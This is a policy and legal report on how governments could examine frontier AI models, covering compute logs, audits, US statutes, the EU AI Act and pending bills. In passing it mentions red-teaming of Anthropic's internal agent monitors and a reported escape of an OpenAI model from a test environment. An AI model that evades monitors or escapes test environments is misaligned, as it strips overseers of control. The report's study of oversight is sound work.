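Outside reviews in 2026 show why a summary alone is weak evidence. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the section making this argument, using non-public material from Anthropic, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

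Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument as a whole did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

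METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A model that never leaves the company has no public users to report such automation, so an official would have only the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate, unless the company also allowed outside tests.

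The review also took time. When METR published it on 8 May, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the original argument did not cover, for about ten weeks. METR's later study of Anthropic went deeper and took months. Even a careful outside review can be out of date by the time it is published, so officials would need some continuing source of information between reviews.

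Reviewers can also test a company's internal safeguards directly. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. No published agreement gives government testers a similar task, although their most successful work on released products has been finding weaknesses in safeguards.

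OpenAI has moved one of its checks to an earlier stage. In November 2026 it said that a model must go through a review before it moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release. The company can then ask whether its employees should have the model at all. This would also be a natural time to notify a government, but the published agreements don't give officials any part in the review. In 2025, Apollo proposed that companies share a "system card", or summary of a model's abilities and safeguards, with relevant agencies before internal deployment. It suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return.

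### What a compute log can prove

A compute log would give officials information that doesn't come from a survey or a company's opinion of its own risks. The software developers use to schedule jobs on their chips records who submitted each job, the number and type of chips it used, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished. Other software may record how busy the chips were, how much power they drew, and how much data passed between them.

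Companies already keep much of this information. Chan and colleagues expect frontier developers to track computing power meticulously to control costs, and note that a large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. Hardware reservations could be the best early warning of a new model. The stated purpose of each job is less reliable because it is often a label set by the person or program that submitted the job.

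With the number of chips and the running time, an official can estimate how much computation a job performed. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, and the total is

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

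At 2 × 10^19 operations a second, the cluster takes about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. SB 53 uses 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model, and the lapsed federal reporting rule used the same number to determine which models companies had to report.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 40% utilisation. At 30%, the cluster would need 77 days to reach 10^26 operations, and at 50% only 46. Many chips can also do about twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers, so an official would need to know the precision too.

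A log is more useful for setting an upper limit on a job's computation. Even at full speed, a 30-day job would need more than 38,500 of these chips to reach 10^26 operations. If a complete and honest log shows a job on 20,000 chips for 30 days, the official can be sure that the job stayed below the threshold. But the official can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete, and the company may have another 50,000 chips in a data centre that the log doesn't cover.

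Small jobs make the total harder to interpret. A hundred jobs that each use 500 chips for 58 days also perform 10^26 operations together, although no single job exceeds 10^24. They might be unrelated experiments, or parts of one training run that the developer has split up. Heavy data traffic between the jobs would suggest a single run, but a developer could reduce the traffic by having the parts exchange results less often.

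Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training a model from using it. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing power may go into generating the attempts, and in a log this looks much like answering customers' questions. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the 10^26-operation threshold, so a developer that labelled this work as ordinary use could greatly understate its training total.

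Ordinary use of a model, called inference, may be the most important activity for research automation, but a training threshold doesn't count it. To produce a token (a word or part of a word), a model needs roughly two operations for each active parameter, meaning each weight it uses at that step. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the 50,000 chips ran at 10% of their maximum speed, they could produce 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A company could run these agents for a year without adding to its training total.

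Compute logs are most useful together with test results, because a count of operations does not measure what a model has learned. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount they need halves in a year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can match one trained with 10^26 the year before. An official who watched only for the 10^26 threshold would miss the newer model.

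### Ways to check a log

The simplest check is to compare the developer's log with another company's records. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which track how many chips each customer uses and for how long so they can bill for them. If a developer reports 10 million chip-hours but its providers billed it for 30 million, it would need to explain the difference. However, a government would have to add up the records from every provider, and some providers are also major investors in the developers they serve. The method doesn't work for companies that own their data centres, such as Google. Cloud providers also usually can't see what a customer's program is doing, because that privacy is part of what customers pay for.

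Electricity records can help officials check the compute logs of privately owned data centres. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, 50,000 busy chips need roughly 50 megawatts before cooling. If a site uses that much power while its log shows idle chips, the log is incomplete. Officials could not tell from power use alone whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

Chip-level attestation would build the check into the hardware. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running. An inspector can verify the signature without trusting the developer. Some recent AI chips can already sign such statements, mainly so customers can trust a rented machine. To support a compute log, chips would also need a tamper-resistant way to count operations or record a fingerprint of the weights at intervals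 during training.

Attestation would require new software and perhaps new chips, and developers would keep using their existing chips for years. Anyone who could extract a chip's key could forge its attestations. Attestation also covers only the chips that an inspector knows about, so it would need a reliable register of who owns which chips. Even when an attestation correctly identifies a program, it doesn't explain why the company ran it.

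In a spot audit, inspectors choose some jobs from the log and ask for the code, settings and saved results. They can then rerun a short part of a job to check whether it produces what the developer claims. The numerical results may differ slightly between runs, so inspectors would have to accept a margin of error, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

The chance of finding a mislabelled job depends heavily on how inspectors choose which jobs to check. If a developer has mislabelled 1% of a very large number of jobs, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. But if the developer has hidden the purpose of one enormous job out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including it. Inspectors would do better to choose jobs in proportion to the computing power they used. If the enormous job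 took a fifth of the chip-hours, 20 draws made this way would have about a 99% chance of finding it.

Audits still can't find a job that is missing from the log, so they work best alongside billing or electricity records. They also need inspectors who understand the code and follow the company closely enough to notice changes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares AI oversight with that of American nuclear plants, where the regulator's on-site inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. An AI inspector with similar access would see much of a developer's research strategy, including experiments that no competitor knows about.

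## Which laws authorise access, and which can compel it?

American officials need very little legal authority to accept a model that a developer offers them. But no federal statute explicitly gives an agency the power to demand one for testing, so officials would have to stretch the meaning of a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The European Union has had the power to examine models since August 2026, and several bills in Congress would create such a power in the United States.

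### Authority to accept a model

A federal agency needs authority from Congress to act, even when the other party consents. NIST's main statute lets it assist industry, develop methods of measurement and sign research agreements. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added AI to NIST's functions. It directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and allows it to set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. These powers comfortably cover testing a model with its developer's consent. Neither statute gives NIST the power to subpoena a developer or enter its premises.

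CAISI appears in neither statute. The Commerce Department created it and can rename, reorganise or close it. Two proposals from 2026 would give it a basis in statute. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. A House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would write the centre into law and have it certify private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Neither account mentions a right to demand access to a model.

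Accepting free help can also cause a legal problem, for example if a developer's engineers spend weeks supporting a government test without charge. The Antideficiency Act, which prohibits officials from taking on debts that Congress has not approved, bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies. Agencies usually solve this by having the company agree in writing not to ask for payment later.

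### What happens if one side walks away

Under a memorandum of understanding, neither side normally has a legal remedy, though a confidentiality agreement signed alongside it may still bind both.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal. Congress created CRADAs so that federal laboratories could work with companies, and the rules are in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a. The laboratory can contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property, but it can't pay the company. The company can contribute all of these as well as money, and it gets the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make under the agreement. CRADAs are useful for model testing because the law expressly allows the laboratory to accept a company's services and property, which removes the doubt about whether it can accept free help.

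A CRADA can be enforceable. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had breached one by disclosing a company's proprietary information. But these agreements commonly let either side withdraw on short notice, often 30 days, so a developer could leave before its next launch without breaching the agreement. Even if a developer refused to hand over a model while still bound by the agreement, the government would struggle to put a dollar value on a test that never took place. A CRADA therefore does more to protect a developer's information than to secure the government's access to models. CAISI has not published its May 2026 agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether they are CRADAs, memoranda or something else.

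A procurement contract gives the government more legal powers. If the supplier defaults, the government can usually end the contract, buy the same thing elsewhere and charge the supplier for the extra cost. That remedy is of little use here, because nobody else sells the same unreleased model. The standard disputes clause is more useful because it requires the contractor to keep performing during a dispute, so a developer that had sold testing access could not lawfully suspend it over a disagreement about scope. The government can also normally end a contract whenever it chooses, but it must then pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, though not for the profit the company expected.

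### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting the president require companies to fill government orders first, but section 705 also lets the president gather information. The president may require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president may also use this power to study whether American industry can support national defence. A court can order a company to comply. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum prison term of one year and a maximum fine of only $10,000.

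President Biden relied on this Act in October 2023. He ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These companies had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how those were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

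The department started with a survey in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent regulation. Each quarter, a company would report on large training runs planned for the next six months, and it would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department had not issued a final version when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the "Biden reporting rule" consisted of an executive order, a survey and a draft regulation.

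Section 705 remained in force after the order ended, but it is one of the Act's temporary provisions. Congress renewed those provisions in 2018 until 30 September 2025, and after that date they have applied only if extended again. Anyone planning to rely on section 705 would need to check that it is in force at the time. The Act's provisions on voluntary agreements among companies are permanent.

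The order ended before any court decided whether section 705 covered AI training. The argument that it does starts from the text: weights are property, data centres are premises, and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials who have to judge whether American industry could withstand a wave of AI-assisted hacking would also need to know what the models can do.

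Opponents reply that section 705 is meant to help administer a statute about supply. That purpose covers asking a developer how many chips it has or whether it could fill a defence order, but asking whether its chatbot resists jailbreaks looks more like product safety regulation. The Supreme Court has also made ambitious readings of old statutes riskier. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

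Whether officials can compel access probably depends on what they ask for. A demand for facts about computing clusters is fairly easy to defend, and there is at least a plausible case for demanding test results the company already has. Hands-on testing is harder to defend, because officials who set a model thousands of hacking tasks are using it rather than inspecting it. An order to provide a model with reduced safeguards would be the hardest to justify if the developer didn't already have one, because the developer would have to make something new.

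The government's power to put its own orders first may not get round this. The government could use it to order testing access and require the developer to supply that access ahead of other customers, but the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Unless the department directs otherwise, a supplier can also reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A model in internal deployment fits that second exception fairly well.

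### Export controls and other demands for records

Export-control law applies when goods, software or know-how pass to another country or to a foreign person. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for the transfer, and can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals working for the company in the United States.

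Under the statute, officials can subpoena records, take testimony and carry out inspections before they grant a licence. They could presumably also make a licence conditional on government testing, which would give the government access through its power over exports. But the condition would bind only developers that wanted a licence, and a company that kept a model in the United States and let only Americans and permanent residents use it would not need one. A frontier developer could restrict its most sensitive internal model this way, although it would be reluctant to shut out its foreign researchers.

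Export rules generally exclude published technology, so they don't cover weights that anyone can download. It is also debatable whether letting a foreign customer query a model on American servers counts as an export, since the weights stay on those servers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

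An order under these powers can stop a transfer almost at once because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual route to judicial review.

Other agencies can also demand information. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments in AI developers. The state laws described earlier compel reports to state officials, and Mills says the Illinois statute also includes third-party audits. These powers produce documents and answers, which a government tester would still have to check against the model.

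### What the Constitution allows

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An access agreement avoids this problem because the developer has consented. But consent covers only what the developer agreed to, and the developer can usually withdraw it.

Officials normally need a warrant to enter a company's premises without consent. An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections, the Supreme Court held that officials could establish probable cause by showing that an inspection followed reasonable general standards, without evidence of a violation in the particular building. A law might similarly provide for testing every model above a stated size, and a judge could approve a test without any sign that the developer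 had done wrong.

The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard, set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries in its past decisions (liquor, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

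Frontier AI would not fit easily as a fifth closely regulated industry. It may be more dangerous than junkyards, and the *Patel* majority did consider whether a business posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare, but the industry has no long history of close federal supervision. Congress could improve the odds that frontier AI would qualify by passing a detailed scheme of registration, testing and record-keeping, so that companies knew what to expect when they entered the business. A vague power to inspect "as needed" would fail the third *Burger* condition.

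Demands for records face a lower standard. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency's demand must fall within its authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information. Under *Patel*, a business must usually have a chance to raise objections with a neutral decision-maker before it is penalised for refusing. A developer could use that chance to delay compliance, and a few weeks' delay might matter a great deal if the demand concerned a fast-improving internal model.

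Officials can act without a warrant when waiting would endanger life. This exception might justify entering a data centre running an AI system that was attacking hospitals. It would be much harder to invoke in the more likely situation, where a developer has a new model whose abilities nobody outside the company has measured.

Developers could also object under the First Amendment that the government may not force companies to speak. A duty to write risk assessments involves more speech by the developer than a duty to let officials run a model, which involves little. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings if they are not unduly burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined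 and handled categories such as hate speech. The court reasoned that the reports forced companies to take positions on contested questions. A developer might make the same argument against having to publish an assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator is safer from a compelled-speech challenge than a requirement to disclose publicly. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a US appeals court rejected an investment manager's claim that reporting its holdings to the securities regulator was unconstitutional compelled speech. This helps an access scheme, because officials need the results more than the public needs the raw details.

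An order forbidding a developer to publish model weights would face stronger free-speech objections than a duty to allow testing, because a ban on publication resembles censorship. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court treated source code as protected expression, but it is unsettled whether the same protection covers weights, which are billions of learned numbers.

### How far clause 3(c) goes

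Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, only stops officials from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing. An official who found that authority in a statute could still use it.

The clause's short list also omits compulsory reporting and compulsory tests that leave the developer free to release the model whatever the result. The clause covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models but does not mention their use inside a company. A developer would argue that using one model to build the next is development, and might be right. Even so, the clause does not mention a requirement to let inspectors watch that work if it can proceed without their approval.

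Trump or a successor could delete the clause by amending the order, but that would not create a power to license. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. A president who wanted to compel access would still need the authority to do so from a statute or the Constitution.

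### The European power to evaluate

The European Union adopted this kind of statute, the AI Act, in 2024. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act makes it keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

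Article 92 extends access from documents to the model itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model if the information it obtained under article 91 was not enough to assess compliance. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, without having to show that the company's paperwork was inadequate. In both cases, the office must consult the board of national representatives and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

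The Commission can request access through an API (the interface software normally uses to query a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not name weights, activations or reduced-safeguard models. The quoted phrase probably covers some of them, but a developer could argue that a particular request was disproportionate. Source code may also be less useful than it sounds, because it can show how a company trained or runs a model, but the abilities officials worry about are in the weights.

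The Commission can fine a provider that denies access for an evaluation up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce it, and the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act combines powers to test models, require reports and restrict or withdraw models, which are scattered or missing in American law.

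The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", in November 2025, and EU legislators negotiated it during 2026. It mostly concerns later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. As proposed, it did not change articles 91 and 92 or postpone the August 2026 date.

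The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under article 92 in its first four months with the power. It may have requested information under article 91 without announcing it, since those requests need not be public. The Act also encourages the AI Office to talk to a company before making a formal demand. Many disputes may be settled in those talks, since both sides know what the office could do next.

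The Act focuses on models placed on the EU market, so it is unclear how far it covers models used only inside a company, and a developer might avoid it by staying out of Europe. An American statute would be harder to avoid, because most of the companies and their staff, and many of their data centres, are in the United States.

### Two bills that are easy to confuse

Two separate bills from September 2026 would make pre-release access compulsory. One is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 18 September. According to Mills, it would require developers to give the NSA full access before release, so that the agency could assess whether a model might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In June, Gottheimer had complained that the executive order's voluntary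 nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

The bill that stopped on 29 September was Virginia Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

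Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. The bill can still proceed by the ordinary route, but it would probably go through the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

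Warner had already introduced a different bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), which went to the Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* shows. It is more intrusive than the September bill in one important respect, because developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. That would go well beyond the access that government testers are known to have had. The September bill was unnumbered when Warner brought it to the floor, and he called it "as pared down as possible".

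A text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), apparently the July bill, defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that "could be modified" to do so. The phrase "could be modified" would let officials count abilities that refusals and filters hide. The definition is broader than the cyber threshold in the executive order, but harder for a company to apply to itself.

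### The other proposals

Congress has considered several other routes to outside review, and they differ most in who would do the examining.

| Proposal | Examiner | What developers would provide | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (House) | NSA | Full access before release | Introduced 18 September 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Senate) | New board in the Commerce Department | Access at least 45 days before release | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |
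| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061 | NSA | Weights and running details at least 21 days before release | Sent to committee in July 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Energy Department | Participation in a federal testing programme | In committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Licensed private assessors | Evidence about safety plans, governance and risk monitoring | Published July 2026 |
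| SAFE AI Act (House) | Outside reviewers, with government oversight | Safety plans and incident reports | Outline only, November 2026 |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Energy Department bill. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and give the department 90 days to set up its programme. Because the definition depends on training, officials might be able to examine a model before the developer had chosen a release date. The bills that count back from a launch have the same weakness as the executive order.

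Hawley's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. Warner's July bill sets a minimum of $100,000 for each day the model remains available, or $36.5 million over a year. A developer earning billions from a new model could afford Warner's minimum, so the bill's deterrent effect would depend on how much higher the fines could go.

The FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), relies on private assessors. Under the bill's text, a licensed body reviews whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Such a body could examine a company's internal practices, which a short test of a finished product would miss. It would be less suited to questions that depend on classified knowledge of weapons.

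Some Senate negotiators wanted to go further than access. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report, says senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that these talks had stalled by the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill. Cruz said that day he was still working on a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

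Two more bills concern shutting AI down rather than examining it. The Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act followed an OpenAI model's escape from a test environment in July, according to frameworkbysettra (2026), in *The Framework Podcast*. In mid-September the Senate blocked a request by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That episode is separate from Cruz's objection two weeks later.

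Compulsory testing has support in both parties, but that does not mean they agree on who should run it. Hawley called for mandatory pre-release testing on the same day that Cruz stopped Warner's bill, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made no commitment to legislate. State law is another obstacle. Cruz wants federal rules to deal with it, whereas the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe their proposal as a floor that states can build on. The Act's outline, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Its sponsors were still seeking comments on the legislative text in late November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be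 reintroduced.

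## How are trade secrets and model weights protected?

A developer that gives government testers access to a model relies on secrecy laws that Congress wrote for other industries, the promises in its agreement, and the security of the place where the testing happens. The laws protect fairly well against leaks by officials and records requests by rivals, but much less against contractors, allied governments and thieves.

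### What a developer stands to lose

A model's weights are usually its developer's most valuable secret. In a 2024 report, RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because anyone who steals them gets the product of all the organisation's spending on data, chips and research. Weights are easy to identify because they are files that a company can store in known places.

Training methods are harder to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. A few lines of code or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it.

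Other secrets lose their value at different speeds. A launch date is worth little after the launch. Rivals who learn of an unreleased capability know that it is possible and may start work on it the same day. The design of a safeguard stays sensitive for as long as the developer uses it.

The people who might obtain these secrets also differ. Criminals and foreign spies would want the weights most. A rival can legally file a records request at little cost. An official who leaves for a competitor may remember methods and plans. Another agency may want test results for its own purposes, and an allied government may receive them through a testing partnership.

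### Officials who talk

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations "to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs. The Act covers anything officials learn through their duties, which would include what they learn by testing a model.

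The Act does not cover everyone who might take part in a test. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, lists the defendant's federal office or employment as the first thing they must prove. Scientists at a federally funded research centre and British officials would therefore generally fall outside the Act.

The Act may not cover former officials. It applies to a private-sector employee who "is or was assigned" to an agency on exchange, but to an ordinary official only while "being an officer or employee". A defence lawyer could argue that Congress chose the different wording deliberately, so the Act does not bind officials who have left. The developer could still sue them for misusing a trade secret, and theft of trade secrets is a separate federal crime with a maximum of ten years in prison. But it is difficult to prove that somebody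 took a method to a new workplace in their head.

The words "authorized by law" in the Trade Secrets Act leave another gap. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a valid regulation with a basis in statute can authorize disclosure. An agency that has legal authority to share test results with another agency therefore does not break the Act by doing so. The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the Act and can only ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release the information.

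Prosecutors rarely use the Act. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from the federal enforcement tracker TRAC, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026.

### Rivals who ask

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor, request an agency's records. Its fourth exemption allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person."

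The leading case on this exemption is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The lower courts accepted that publishing the figures could hurt the shops, but not that it would cause "substantial competitive harm", the test many courts had used since the 1970s. The Supreme Court abolished that test. It held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

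Since 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington had already protected information that companies submitted voluntarily and did not usually publish. Developers would therefore benefit more from the 2019 ruling if Congress made testing compulsory.

According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, an assurance of confidentiality can be express, as in a letter or regulation, or implied by an agency's long practice. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that agencies should also treat privately held information as confidential if nothing suggested they would publish it. But if the agency said beforehand that it would publish the information, Exemption 4 does not apply. A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by including an express assurance of confidentiality in its agreement.

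The exemption has protected technical data held by a safety regulator. In September 2025, a federal judge let the road-safety agency withhold information it had received from Tesla, relying on a declaration by a Tesla engineering director that the company kept the information private (Department of Justice, *Greenspan v. DOT*).

Other rulings limit what agencies can withhold. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* describes a case about drug-approval records in which the court required an agency to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests. In July 2025, another appeals court ordered the release of reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces, which the Labor Department had withheld as "commercial" (*Ctr. for Investigative Reporting v. US DOL*, opinion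 by Johnstone, 2025).

Exemption 4's requirement that information be "obtained from a person" could cause more trouble for AI testing. A design document that a developer hands over clearly meets it. But if government scientists find that the developer's model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, they produced that result themselves. In *Bloomberg v. Federal Reserve* (2010), an appeals court refused to apply the exemption to records of loans that the central bank had made, because the bank had generated the information. An agency might still classify a test report, or withhold one that would reveal the developer's own secrets, but exemption 4 doesn't clearly cover the result on its own.

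### Two more statutes, one about to expire

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can fill that gap. Under a CRADA, the laboratory must keep a partner's trade secrets confidential. Its director may also choose to withhold results of the joint work for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. However, CAISI's testing agreements might not be CRADAs.

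The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal immunity when they follow its rules for sharing information about hacking threats and defences with each other or the government. It also exempts what they share with the government from FOIA and preserves trade-secret protection. A software flaw that a model discovers would normally qualify for these protections, but a training method, a launch plan or test results on biological weapons normally would not.

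As of 5 December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. It had lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) identifies the latest extension as Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year renewal and the Senate version did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants limits on the cybersecurity agency CISA in return, because he believes its past work threatened free speech. If the Act lapses, information companies have already shared will stay protected, but anything they share afterwards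 will not. An access agreement that relied on the Act would need its own confidentiality terms as a backup.

### When official disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

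The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such promise for earlier data, and the Court did not accept the Trade Secrets Act as a substitute. After 1978, the amended law gave companies notice of how the agency might use and disclose their data, so a company that submitted data anyway could not claim a taking.

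A written promise of confidentiality therefore gives a developer a possible claim for compensation and strengthens its position under FOIA. But the developer would normally receive money after the disclosure, when the information could not be made secret again, and a court would have to decide what the information was worth. The claim also covers only official government actions, so the developer would need another remedy if a rogue employee sold the weights or a foreign state stole them.

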